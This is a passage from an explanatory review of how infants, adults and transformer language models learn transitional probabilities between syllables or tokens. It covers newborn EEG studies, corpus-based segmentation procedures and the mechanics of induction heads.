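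The claim that newborns retain *only* the first syllable rests on the absence of a detectable reaction to the wrong ending, but that reaction may have been too small to detect in 31 infants. The newborns also may not have learned anything about position. First syllables were the surprising ones in the stream, so they may have attracted more attention. Fló and colleagues argue against this because *di* at the end of *napodi* evoked no special response compared with *napolu*. But *lu* is also the first syllable of a word, so both items end in a syllable that had been surprising, and comparing them cannot rule out the attention explanation.

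Three years later, the same group asked whether newborns learn patterns in speech sounds more readily than other patterns. Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates*, combined six syllables with six synthetic voices. For 34 newborns, the syllables formed three fixed pairs, such as *pe* followed by *tu*, while the voices changed at random. For another 33, the voices formed the pairs and the syllables changed at random. For whichever feature formed the pairs, the transitional probabilities were 1.0 within pairs and 0.5 between them.

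Newborns who could separate syllables from voices had only six elements to track, whereas those who treated each combination of syllable and voice as a separate sound would have had to learn 36, with transitional probabilities of only 1/6 within pairs and 1/12 between pairs.

Brain activity peaked at 2 hertz, the rate of the pairs, both in newborns who heard syllable pairs and in those who heard voice pairs. Both groups later responded differently to the pairs than to sequences that joined the end of one pair to the start of another, and they did not differ reliably in how well they learned. Among 57 adults, those who heard syllable pairs were better at telling the pairs from other sequences than those who heard voice pairs, who barely succeeded. Newborns may therefore start without the adult advantage for syllables, although the adults had to give ratings while the newborns only had to listen.

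One difference between the groups of newborns was that those who had learned syllable pairs showed an additional brain response about half a second after a test item began. Fló and colleagues suggest that this response is an early form of the N400, which adults show when they process the meaning of words, and that newborns already treat recurring syllables as possible words. This is speculative, and the response occurred for both familiar pairs and straddling sequences, so it does not show that the infants recognised anything.

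An infant can learn without showing a peak. In another study by this group, newborns learned the transitional probabilities in a stream of four-syllable words but showed no entrainment to the words. This result is also evidence against the idea that the peak is only a series of reactions to surprising syllables, because the first syllable of a four-syllable word is just as hard to predict.

The three newborn studies are good evidence that infants can learn which sounds go together within days of birth, even while asleep. They do not show that newborns compute conditional probabilities, because in all three, as in the 1996 infant study, the pairs of syllables or voices inside a unit were also more frequent than the pairs across a boundary.

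The speed of learning may change little with age. Choi and colleagues (2020) found that entrainment in six-month-olds rose mostly during the first 90 seconds, and its time course did not differ reliably from the one in Batterink and Paller's adults. Infants with stronger entrainment also showed a stronger preference for nonwords afterwards. But only 18 infants provided both entrainment and preference data, too few to rule out a moderate difference from adults.

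### Entrainment and rhythm

*Words and Meters*, which came out in December 2025, linked infants' entrainment to words with their rhythmic ability. Dutch infants heard up to nine minutes of an artificial language and eight minutes of a repeated tone pattern. The pattern's beats came every 0.2 seconds in groups of four, but many were silent, including some that would normally be emphasised. To follow the metre (the grouping of beats), infants had to infer it from an incomplete pattern.

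Forty infants provided usable data for the language and 41 for the rhythm. The rank correlation between entrainment to the words and to the metre was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.42. The data were 6.5 times as probable if there was a positive correlation as if there was none. Neither kind of entrainment was related to age between six and nine months. The infants' parents also took rhythm tests, but the results neither established nor ruled out a link with their children's scores.

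Differences in recording quality could make the two responses correlate, since a cleaner recording makes both look stronger. To test this, the researchers checked ten other pairs of frequencies and found no convincing correlation. This check is weaker than it seems, because most of those frequencies matched no rhythm in the sounds, and a clean recording cannot strengthen a response that isn't there. Syllables and beats are a better comparison, since infants should respond to both. The correlation between those responses was only 0.09, but there was too little data to rule out a real one.

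The infants did not hear a random stream either. In Batterink and Paller's study, adults differed in word-rate entrainment even when the stream contained no words, so the infants' scores may partly reflect how readily they group sounds of any kind. That tendency would explain a link with musical metre even if infants did not differ in how well they learn syllable statistics.

### Where in the brain does the learning happen?

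Scalp electrodes locate brain activity only roughly. In *Learning hierarchical sequence representations across human cortex and hippocampus*, Henin, Turk-Browne and colleagues (2021) recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 17 epilepsy patients who listened to ten minutes of a language with four words. Sixteen showed entrainment at the word rate, and none showed it for random syllables. In a forced-choice test afterwards, the patients chose the words 45% of the time, no better than guessing. While listening, however, they had responded to repeated syllables about 0.2 seconds faster in the language than in the random stream.

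The researchers then compared the patterns of activity that different syllables evoked. If a group of electrodes responds similarly to *tu*, *pi* and *ro*, for example, it carries information about the word *tupiro*. If it responds similarly to the first syllables of all the words, it carries information about a syllable's position within a word.

| Electrodes | Main location | Syllables with similar responses |
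|---|---|---|
| Followed both syllables and words | superior temporal gyrus, which processes sound | those that were equally predictable |
| Followed only words | inferior frontal gyrus and anterior temporal lobe | those in the same position, and those in the same word |
| In the hippocampus | hippocampus | those in the same word |

These groupings were absent in the first two minutes and present in the last two, which suggests that the patients learned them. Different areas seem to hold different information about the same stream. But the statistical tests resampled electrodes and did not compare patients, so they provide little evidence about whether another 17 people would show the same division. Similar responses to the syllables of a word also don't necessarily mean that the hippocampus stores the word as a chunk, since strong links between the syllables could have the same effect.

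The hippocampus is a puzzling place to find such learning because it is best known for memories of single events. Learning that *bi* usually follows *pa* requires combining many occasions, whereas you can remember where you parked today only if you keep that memory separate from yesterday's. In 2017, Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed a computer model in which two pathways through the hippocampus divide these tasks. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) describes how the model works.

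Both pathways start in the entorhinal cortex, which sends information to the hippocampus. The longer one runs through two areas, the dentate gyrus and CA3, before reaching a third, CA1. Very few cells in the dentate gyrus are active at once, so even similar experiences activate different cells, and the connections change quickly enough to store an event after one exposure. The shorter pathway goes straight to CA1. Its connections change more slowly, and similar experiences activate many of the same cells. Each time *pa* and *bi* occur together, the model adjusts these connections a little, until the two syllables evoke overlapping activity and one helps predict the other.

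*Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* reports that when Schapiro and colleagues disabled the longer pathway in the model, the shorter one could still learn the regularities. Some evidence from patients fits this. Singh and Schapiro cite a person with damage to the dentate gyrus who could still learn statistical regularities. In two other studies, patients with amnesia from wider damage scored at or near chance on tests with shapes, syllables, scenes and tones.

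The evidence that the hippocampus is involved in statistical learning is weakest for speech. Several brain-imaging studies of syllable streams found activity in the superior temporal and inferior frontal gyri but not in the hippocampus, although studies with tones did find hippocampal activity. Imaging may have missed the activity that Henin and colleagues recorded directly, or the hippocampus may matter less for syllables than for other materials.

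Aslin and Saffran doubt that any one region is responsible for statistical learning. The areas they list also include the anterior cingulate cortex and, in monkeys, the inferotemporal cortex, which processes what the animal sees. They suggest having several mechanisms protects the ability against brain damage. They also recommend studying infants, whose slower brain responses should be easier to separate into stages.

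Amnesic patients took their tests after the stream had ended, so they may have learned the regularities and then lost them. This could explain why they do so badly even if other brain regions can take over from the hippocampus. Singh and Schapiro therefore call for measurements during listening, such as neural entrainment. If patients with hippocampal damage showed a normal peak at the word rate and still failed the later test, the hippocampus would be necessary for retaining the regularities but not for detecting them.

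## Would syllable statistics find the words in real speech?

The artificial languages in most of these experiments have four to six words, usually of the same length and about equally common. Children hear thousands of different words of varying length, a few of them constantly and most of them rarely. Even if infants can learn from syllable statistics, the statistics of real speech may not be reliable enough to find words.

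Syllable statistics look promising in some examples. *Word Segmentation Cues in German Child-Directed Speech* cites an estimate that the transitional probability in "pretty baby" is 0.8 from *pre* to *tty* but 0.0003 from *tty* to *ba*. To test how typical this is, researchers run segmentation procedures on transcripts of speech to children and compare the results with the real words.

### Cutting English at its weakest links

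*Universal Grammar, statistics or both?* (Yang, 2004) tested the rule that cuts speech at every local minimum. Yang took 226,178 words of English speech to children, looked up their pronunciations in a dictionary and divided them into syllables. He then removed the spaces between words but kept the breaks between utterances. Only 41.6% of the words the rule produced were correct (its precision), and it found 23.3% of the actual words (its recall).

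The main problem is one-syllable words. Take "see the big baby", with invented transitional probabilities:

| Link | Transitional probability | Local minimum? | Below 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| see the | 0.10 | no | yes |
| the big | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| big ba | 0.05 | no | yes |
| ba by | 0.90 | no | no |

The rule makes a single cut and produces *seethe* and *bigbaby*, so it gets none of the four words right. To isolate *the*, it would have to cut on both sides, but two neighbouring links can't each be weaker than the other. For the same reason, it can't isolate any one-syllable word in the middle of an utterance. In Yang's sample, a one-syllable word was followed by another one-syllable word 85% of the time.

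Yang then added the principle that a word has only one main stress. "Big bad wolf" has three stresses, so it must be three words. The program used the statistics only where stress left the boundary uncertain, as in "language acquisition". A third program used no statistics. It stored the words it found and used them to find new ones, starting with utterances that had only one stress and so had to be single words. Children make mistakes that suggest they do something similar, such as saying "I was have" because they took *behave* to be two words.

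| Procedure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Local minima | 41.6% | 23.3% |
| Local minima and stress | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Stress and known words, no statistics | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| A boundary after every syllable | at least 72% | at least 83% |

The last row is calculated from the size of Yang's sample, not reported by him. The sample had 263,660 syllables, or 1.17 per word, so at least 83% of the words must have had one syllable. A program that cut after every syllable would find all of those one-syllable words. It would miss every longer word, such as *baby*, but would still do about as well as the program that combined statistics with stress. High scores on English are therefore weak evidence that a procedure has learned anything.

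Gambell and Yang (2004) suggest in *Statistics Learning and Universal Grammar*, a conference paper with the same results, that statistical learning may play no role in how children actually find words. The results don't establish this, because they show only that one rule fails on English, and other procedures, such as the Bayesian model, don't depend on local minima. Yang also acknowledges that the stress principle doesn't work for small grammatical words, and that researchers still had to measure how reliably stress is marked in recorded speech.

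### Collecting familiar sequences

Infants may notice sequences that keep coming up and ignore the rest, rather than try to divide every utterance into words. Swingley (2005), in *Statistical clustering and the contents of the infant vocabulary*, modelled such a learner using about 42,000 words of English spoken to six infants and 25,000 words of Dutch spoken to one.

Swingley's program treated a single syllable as a word if it was frequent enough. Sequences of two or three syllables had to be frequent and also have high mutual information between neighbouring syllables. If a longer sequence qualified, its parts did not count as separate words, so *telephone* ruled out *lephone*. Swingley tried every possible cutoff for "high". At a fairly strict cutoff, the program found 270 real English words and 178 Dutch ones, with about one mistake for every four real words.

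This accuracy of about 80% isn't directly comparable with Yang's 41.6%. Yang scored every occurrence of every word, while Swingley scored a list on which each item appeared once and didn't count missed words against the score. About 200 of the 270 English words had only one syllable, so the program could accept them without using any information about links between syllables.

The links mattered for the 68 longer words. When Swingley used frequency alone, the list included many common phrases, such as *do you* and *are you*. Mutual information alone also did badly, because two words that occur together only once or twice can seem strongly linked. The two measures worked much better together, so in real speech a learner benefits from tracking both how often syllables occur together and how well they predict each other.

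The mistakes were often reasonable. At a slightly looser cutoff, 40 of the 44 two-syllable mistakes in English were pairs of whole words, such as *come on*. A child who stored *come on* as one word would miss a boundary without splitting a word.

A more serious problem is that Swingley, like Yang, gave his program dictionary pronunciations with clear syllable boundaries. In "Who's a pretty girl?", a listener may hear the *z* sound of *who's* as the start of the next syllable. When Swingley let consonants shift between syllables this way, accuracy fell to about 40%. So the method depends heavily on infants hearing syllable boundaries where the dictionary puts them.

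### Other languages

Saksida, Langus and Nespor compared two rules for dividing speech to children into words, using nine languages. One rule placed a boundary wherever the statistical link between two syllables was weaker than the links on either side. The other placed a boundary wherever the link fell below a fixed value. *Words, more words ... and statistics* (2016), a press release from their institute, reports that the rules correctly identified between 49% and 86% of words. When one rule did especially well on a language, the other did significantly worse.

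The fixed cutoff worked best for languages with a rhythm like that of English, and local minima worked best for languages with a rhythm like that of Japanese. Word length probably explains part of this, because languages with English-like rhythm tend to have shorter words. A fixed cutoff can cut on both sides of a syllable, which helps it find short words. In "see the big baby", for example, a cutoff of 0.20 finds all four words.

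An infant would need some way to choose the right rule. According to the press release, rhythm could help, since newborns are already sensitive to it. Saksida and colleagues conclude that infants may have to rely mainly on cues other than statistics when they begin to segment speech.

Whole words are also harder to find in languages that build long words from many parts, as *The statistical signature of morphosyntax* (Gervain and Guevara Erra, 2012) illustrates with Hungarian. *Iskoláinkban*, "in our schools", is one word made of a stem and three endings. The same endings attach to many stems, so some syllables in the word may only weakly predict the next. A learner who split the word at those points would find useful pieces of Hungarian but not the whole word.

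### Making the laboratory more like real life

Experimenters have also tested this question by making what people hear more like natural language. In *Testing the limits of statistical learning for word segmentation*, Johnson and Tyler (2010) tested 96 infants learning Dutch, each of whom heard an artificial language with four words. In one version, all the words had two syllables. In the other, two had two syllables and two had three. Transitional probabilities in both versions were 1.0 within words and between 0.2 and 0.5 across word boundaries.

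| Word lengths | Age | Listening time for words | Listening time for part-words | Infants who listened longer to part-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.5 months | 7.44 s | 8.38 s | 16 of 24 |
| Equal | 8 months | 6.56 s | 7.64 s | 16 of 24 |
| Mixed | 5.5 months | 7.14 s | 7.03 s | 12 of 24 |
| Mixed | 8 months | 8.13 s | 8.31 s | 14 of 24 |

Infants distinguished words from part-words only when the words were all the same length, and the difference between the two versions was statistically reliable. Their success with equal lengths also strengthens the evidence that infants use conditional probability. In the 1998 study, the part-words contained an unusually frequent pair of syllables, but in this study every test item was a single pair, and all the pairs had occurred equally often.

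The infants' failure with words of mixed lengths shows that this learning is fragile, but not that infants can't learn such words. The mixed-length version had ten different syllables and the uniform-length version had eight, although infants in earlier studies had coped with twelve. Johnson and Tyler accept that the infants might have succeeded with longer exposure.

The way people speak to infants seems to help too. Krogh and colleagues describe an experiment by Thiessen, Hill and Saffran (2005) in which seven-month-olds learned words of mixed length when the speaker used the exaggerated intonation people use with infants, but not when she spoke as if to an adult. The intonation may have held their attention or helped them find some of the word boundaries.

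A familiar word can also help. *When Mommy Comes to the Rescue of Statistics* (Mersad and Nazzi, 2012) showed this in the *maman* experiment mentioned earlier. The French-learning infants failed on the mixed-length language when the experimenters replaced *maman* with a similar-sounding made-up word, so an extra word in the stream was not enough.

Mersad and Nazzi conclude that infants combined the known word with the statistics. However, *maman* preceded every word in a fifth of its occurrences, so the infants heard each two-syllable test word directly after *maman* nine times, but never heard a part-word there. An infant who remembered the two syllables after *maman* would have recognised the test words without using the statistics.

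Pelucchi, Hay and Saffran (2009) found that English-learning infants used transitional probabilities in a real language, Italian. This is better evidence about natural speech than another synthetic stream, but Mersad and Nazzi point out that the speaker used infant-directed speech and that the Italian words had the stress pattern most common in English. Stress could not have produced the result alone, though it may have made the task easier. Natural speech also contains other cues, so it is hard to tell how much the infants relied on the statistics.

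### A thousand words, most of them rare

Frank, Tenenbaum and Gibson (2013), in *Learning and Long-Term Retention of Large-Scale Artificial Languages*, tested whether adults could cope with a much larger vocabulary. Four people each listened to a different artificial language for an hour a day over ten days, mostly while exercising or travelling. Each language had 1,000 words of varying length. Sentences averaged four words, and each was followed by a short silence.

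The words followed a Zipfian distribution, as words in natural languages roughly do. In such a distribution, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In a stream of 60,000 words, the most common word occurred about 8,000 times and the rarest about ten times each.

This makes transitional probabilities less reliable. The languages had only 336 syllables, so each syllable appeared in about nine words on average. If a syllable begins both a common word and a rare one, it is usually followed by the next syllable of the common word, so the transitional probability inside the rare word is low. The most common word makes up 13% of the stream, so the transitional probability across the boundary before it can be fairly high.

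After the ten days, the participants listened to new sentences, saw them written as rows of syllables, and clicked where they thought the word boundaries were. Their boundaries were much more accurate than randomly placed ones and than those of four untrained people who took the same test. Their scores had not fallen one or two months later. Three of them took a surprise forced-choice test after three years and recognised the most common words almost perfectly, but showed no sign of remembering the rare ones.

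The experiment tested only four adults, so it shows that such learning is possible, but not how common it is or whether infants can do the same. The silences between sentences also helped, because each one marked a word boundary. Still, the experiment rules out the strongest version of the objection, that this kind of learning works only with a few equally common words.

The uneven frequencies may even be an advantage. Kurumada, Meylan and Frank had already tested adults on smaller languages of this kind, and reported that Zipfian frequencies helped people find words in context and that people recognised common words best. Zipfian frequencies probably help because a very common word soon becomes familiar, and listeners can then use it to tell where the neighbouring words begin and end, much as the French infants could use *maman*.

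### Stress, phrases and known words

In English and Dutch, most two-syllable words in everyday use have a strong syllable followed by a weak one, as in *baby*. Infants learn to use this pattern to find words. In *Cross-language word segmentation by 9-month-olds*, Houston, Jusczyk and colleagues (2000) taught English- and Dutch-learning infants pairs of Dutch words and then played them passages of Dutch. Both groups recognised strong-weak words in the passages, although the English learners did not know Dutch.

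Infants need to know which stress pattern is typical before they can use stress to find words, but they need to know some words to learn that pattern. Syllable statistics might supply those first words. In Swingley's English sample, weak-strong pairs were more common than strong-weak ones overall, because speech contains so many sequences like "the dog". But among the two-syllable sequences his program collected, strong-weak ones outnumbered all other patterns combined. An infant who collected sequences in the same way could learn the typical pattern from them.

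If infants use syllable statistics before other cues, younger infants should rely on them more. Experiments in which stress and statistics mark different word boundaries partly support this. Perruchet and Tillmann report that eight-month-olds followed stress and similar cues in a study by Johnson and Jusczyk (2001), while Thiessen and Saffran (2003) found that younger infants followed the statistics. But infants have already heard a lot of speech by seven or eight months, so these results do not show which cues they used to find their first words.

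*Early Syllabic Segmentation of Fluent Speech by Infants Acquiring French* argues that infants instead begin with the basic rhythmic unit of their language, which is the strong-weak pair in English and Dutch and the syllable in French. The paper reports that French-learning infants use syllables when they first begin to segment speech. Researchers still have to explain how infants discover the right unit.

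Phrases can make words easier to find. Johnson and Seidl (2008) point out that the edge of every phrase is also the edge of a word, and they found that Dutch-learning six-month-olds could pick out whole clauses from speech. An infant who notices the edges of phrases gets some word boundaries without any statistics and has shorter stretches of speech left to divide.

These edges can also keep infants from recognising a word whose syllables occur in the right order. Swingley describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds who knew the sound of *beacon* recognised it in "The very large beacon fused to the ice" but not in "The very large bee confused all the mice". The second sentence contains nearly the same two syllables in a row, but the infants evidently heard a boundary between them.

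Once learners know some words, those words may matter more than the statistics, as *Familiar units prevail over statistical cues in word segmentation* states in its title. Goriely and colleagues built a computer program that combined known words with cues from sounds, and it outperformed two programs that each emphasised one of these in 15 of 26 languages. How much infants gain from combining cues depends on how often the cues mark the same boundaries in the speech they hear. Jarosz and Johnson (2013) describe the extent of this overlap as unclear.

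### Does laboratory performance predict vocabulary?

Infants remember words from ordinary speech before they can use them. Swingley cites a study by Jusczyk and Hohne (1997) in which eight-month-olds heard storybooks at home and recognised frequent words from the stories several days later. If syllable statistics help infants build this store of familiar words, infants who learn more from the statistics should later have larger vocabularies, other things being equal.

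Lany and Saffran (2011), in *Interactions between statistical and semantic information in infant language development*, looked for a related link in 22-month-olds. The infants heard an artificial language with two categories of words, which differed in how they sounded and in which words came before them. Infants with larger vocabularies used the preceding words to learn what new words meant, while those with smaller vocabularies relied on how the new words sounded.

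This connects vocabulary with the use of sequence statistics, but not with finding words in a continuous stream. Lany and Saffran also measured both at about the same age, so knowing more words may have made the infants better at using the statistics. Testing infants before they know many words and measuring their vocabulary a year or more later would make that explanation less likely. It would not rule out a shared cause, such as how much speech a child hears at home. Infant listening scores also have low reliability, which could hide a real relationship.

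## How does a transformer learn transitional probabilities?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, can learn transitional probabilities during training (in-weights learning) or from the text it is reading (in-context learning). In-weights learning is why a model trained on English text will usually predict "Obama" after "Barack". It captures averages over the whole training text, which are little help if someone gives the model an unbroken stream of *pabiku*, *tibudo*, *golatu* and *daropi*, four words from the infant experiments. To predict what follows *tu* in that stream, the model has to learn in context.

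### Why prediction leads to conditional probability

Nobody programs a language model to calculate transitional probabilities. They follow from the training task, and the simplest case is a predictor that sees only the previous token. After each token X, it has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the possible next tokens. If q(Y) is the share it gives to Y, its surprisal after X, summed over the training text, is

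total surprisal after X = −Σ count(XY) × log₂ q(Y)

where the sum runs over every possible Y. Raising q(Y) slightly lowers this total at a rate proportional to count(XY) ÷ q(Y). If that ratio is larger for one continuation than for another, moving some probability from the second to the first lowers the total. The total is therefore smallest when the ratio is the same for every continuation that occurs, which makes q(Y) proportional to count(XY). Because the shares add up to 1, the best prediction is

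q(Y) = count(XY) ÷ count(X)

and this is the transitional probability.

In the earlier string *ko ri sa ri nu me nu me sa ri nu me*, *ri* comes before *nu* twice and before *sa* once. Four predictors would have these surprisals after *ri*:

| Predictor | q(*nu*) | q(*sa*) | Total surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Transitional probabilities | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.75 |
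| Too confident | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.97 |
| Joint probabilities | 0.18 | 0.09 | 8.38 |

Joint probabilities do badly because pairs that begin with *ri* make up only 27% of all pairs, so the other 73% of the probability goes to syllables that never follow *ri*.

When X is common, predictions after it contribute more to the overall surprisal, so training may improve them sooner, but the frequency of X doesn't change the best prediction. Backward transitional probability plays no direct part in training, because only predictions of what comes next are scored.

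### Pair statistics in the parameters

A transformer normally turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers that add information from earlier tokens, and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, consider a transformer with no layers. It can use only the current token to predict the next one, so it can at best approximate the probability of each token given the one before it. Larger transformers contain the same direct path from input to output, which seems to supply pairs that general grammatical rules would not predict, such as "Barack Obama".

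Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for stored statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens (bigrams) in language models with up to a billion parameters. They searched for a small set of parameters that could imitate bigram counts when nearly all the others were set to zero. In the largest model, Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters they searched were enough to produce surprisals that correlated at 0.96 with those calculated from bigram counts, compared with 0.63 for the complete model. The first layer held more of these parameters than any other layer.

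The search selected parameters for their ability to imitate pair counts, so it may have partly created the mechanism it found. It even had some success in untrained networks, particularly when Chang and Bergen gave them a trained model's input and output tables. Removing the selected parameters from fully trained models provides stronger evidence, because it made the models' predictions drastically worse.

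### How an induction head counts pairs

Attention heads let a transformer learn from its context. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well each earlier position matches the current one.

Elhage and colleagues found that small transformers with two layers combine two heads into a circuit that can continue a repeated sequence:

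1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, and so marks each position with the token before it.
2. A head in the second layer, the **induction head**, compares the current token with these marks. Where they match, it reads off the token at that position, which is the one that followed the earlier occurrence.

The circuit also worked on random tokens that repeated, so it does not depend on knowing which tokens usually go together.

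Suppose a model treats each syllable as one token and has just read this stretch of the artificial language:

go la tu da ro pi go la tu pa bi ku go la tu da ro pi ti bu do go la tu

The current token is the final *tu*, in position 24. An idealised induction head gives equal weight to every position marked *tu* and none to the rest. The table shows all three matches and two of the other positions.

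| Position | Token there | Mark (token before it) | Match with *tu*? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | tu | la | no | 0 |
| 4 | da | tu | yes | 1/3 |
| 10 | pa | tu | yes | 1/3 |
| 16 | da | tu | yes | 1/3 |
| 19 | ti | pi | no | 0 |

Adding the weights for each token gives *da* a probability of 2/3 and *pa* a probability of 1/3.

The same calculation works for the full three-minute stream from 1998. If one more *tu* follows the stream, the head finds 90 positions marked *tu*, and 45 of them hold *da*. Each match has a weight of 1/90, so the prediction for *da* is

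count(*tu da*) ÷ count(*tu*) = 45 ÷ 90 = 0.5

After *pa*, the head attends to 45 matching positions, all containing *bi*, and after *da* it attends to 90, all containing *ro*. Both predicted probabilities are 1, although *da ro* occurred twice as often as *pa bi*. The head doesn't need a separate step to divide by the count of X, because attention weights always add up to 1.

Real attention is less clear-cut, since positions that don't match usually keep some weight. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, derive what such a head computes. For a context of one token, a match has w times the weight of a mismatch, and the prediction for Y after X is

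[w × count(XY) + count(Y) − count(XY)] ÷ [w × count(X) + N − count(X)]

where N is the number of marked positions, here 810. *Da* occurs 90 times in the stream, 45 of them after *tu*.

| Weight of a match relative to a mismatch | Prediction for *da* after *tu* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |

With a ratio of 1, the head's prediction depends only on how common each syllable is, regardless of the current token. As the ratio rises, the prediction approaches the transitional probability. A mix of the two can be useful early in a stream, when a syllable has occurred only once or twice and its exact counts are unreliable.

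The same paper describes a second way to make estimates more cautious. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text. If the induction head always gives this marker some weight, and the marker supports every token equally, the effect is like adding imaginary observations to a transition counter, as Frank and colleagues did. D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of five different tokens, and these transformers used both methods.

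### How training produces the circuit

The first induction heads that researchers described mainly copied what had followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* that transformers can also learn a statistical version, which combines all the earlier occurrences into a probability. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences built from two or three distinct symbols, and gave each sequence its own random transitional probabilities. The models therefore had to learn to estimate the probabilities from the context rather than memorise one set.

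The models went through three stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability, then they predicted from how often each symbol had occurred in the current sequence. After a long period with little improvement, they switched quite suddenly to pair statistics and came close to the best possible predictions. By then, the first layer attended to the previous symbol and the second to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in the idealised circuit. One-layer models never made the switch.

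The middle stage probably slows learning down. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences in which symbol frequencies were uninformative, the models learned pair statistics much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The two heads also depend on each other, because the marks from the first layer are useful only once the second layer compares them with the current symbol. In a simplified model that could be analysed mathematically, the second layer began to learn this comparison before the first layer learned to look one position back.

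Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, got both kinds of learning from one design. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, but drew the transitional probabilities from a fixed collection of tables. What the models learned depended on how many tables there were:

- With few tables, the models stored them in their parameters. They used the context to work out which table had produced the current sequence, and failed on sequences from new tables.
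- With many tables, the models formed induction heads and could also predict sequences from new tables.
- With an intermediate number, they first formed induction heads and later switched to the stored tables.

Almost all the models began by predicting from the frequencies of single symbols. The experiment also shows that the two routes can overlap, since a model with stored tables still needs the context to choose between them. Choosing from a few known tables requires a shorter sequence than estimating a new one, which helps explain why models eventually rely on stored tables when there are few enough of them.

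### Longer contexts

One previous token is often too little. To reject the phantom word *tazeru*, for example, a predictor needs the previous two syllables.

Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues (2025) proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can count what followed a context of any fixed length. A simpler construction in the same paper uses two heads in the first layer. One combines the last few tokens, up to and including each position, into a single list of numbers, and the other does the same for the tokens just before that position. Each token has three times the weight of the one after it, so the same tokens in a different order produce a different list. The second layer then finds earlier positions whose preceding tokens match the current ones. A single-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger to count what followed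 even a one-token context.

The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, without showing that training will find them. *What One Cannot, Two Can* does prove that training succeeds in a simplified model, but only for contexts of one token. Edelman and colleagues had trained transformers on sequences where the next symbol depended on the previous two. Models with three heads per layer learned pair statistics first and then learned to use both symbols, but models with one head per layer never got beyond pairs. That failure doesn't contradict the proof, because Edelman's models lacked the processing steps that the proof's construction uses between attention layers.

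Longer contexts also recur less often. A language with 12 syllables has 144 possible two-syllable contexts, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible two-token contexts. Blurred matching helps here too, by letting a head give some weight to places where only part of the context matches. D'Angelo and colleagues generated sequences in which contexts with the same last token tended to have similar continuations. Their trained models gave more weight to matches on the last token than to matches on the one before it.

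Sometimes the token that best predicts the next one is further back, and the model must infer where. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which each token depended on just one earlier token. This was the previous token in some sequences and a token two or more places back in others. The transitional probabilities never changed, so the models could store them but had to infer the distance from the context.

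Small transformers with three attention layers learned to find how far back the best predictor lies, while those with two did not. The first layer compares how well the tokens at each possible distance back predict each token, the second combines these comparisons across the sequence, and the third uses the token at the distance that has predicted best so far. Such a circuit could in principle handle the alternating tones used by Creel, Newport and Aslin, where the best predictor was two tones back.

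### Models trained on real text

The experiments on statistical induction heads used small models and artificial sequences. Researchers have found a similar order of learning in models trained on real text, although those models store the statistics in their parameters. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that early in training, models' predictions approximate the overall frequencies of words, then pair probabilities, before becoming more nuanced.

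Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to more than 1,400 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared the models' predictions with the probability of each word given the zero to four words before it, calculated from counts in the training text. As training continued, the predictions most closely matched probabilities based on longer and longer contexts, and moved away from those based on shorter ones. Larger models moved further away.

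The same order appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two other kinds of network that process sequences without a transformer's attention, so induction heads cannot be the general reason for it. A more likely reason is that the training text contains more data on simple statistics. A model can learn overall frequencies from every token, but it can learn what follows "Barack" only from the tokens that come after that word.

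According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), induction heads appear suddenly early in training in language models of every size with more than one layer, just as in-context learning improves sharply. Disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence that they are responsible for in-context learning in large models is weaker, and later researchers have attributed learning from a few worked examples to a different set of heads.

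Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for when induction heads appear:

training tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the number of sequences the model processes before each time it adjusts its parameters, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. The formula fitted models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

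For induction heads to form, the training text also has to contain enough repeated pairs to make a circuit for using them useful. The heads did not form when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter. They also did not form when only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair, even at a sequence length where they had formed in other runs. In further experiments, whether they formed depended on both how often pairs recurred and how reliable those pairs were.

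These studies of large models mostly identified induction heads by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring whether a head attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Passing this test shows that a head can attend to the right position, but not that it would predict *da* with a probability of 0.5 after 45 occurrences in 90. Researchers have demonstrated that kind of estimate in small models.

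### Do models learn the most general patterns first?

Two studies from 2026 used methods from human statistical learning research to study how small transformers learn artificial grammars. In Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, the core of every sentence contained one token from each of four 40-token categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. The researchers divided some categories into halves and quarters so that, for instance, a token from one quarter of P could be followed only by the ten tokens in the matching quarter of Q.

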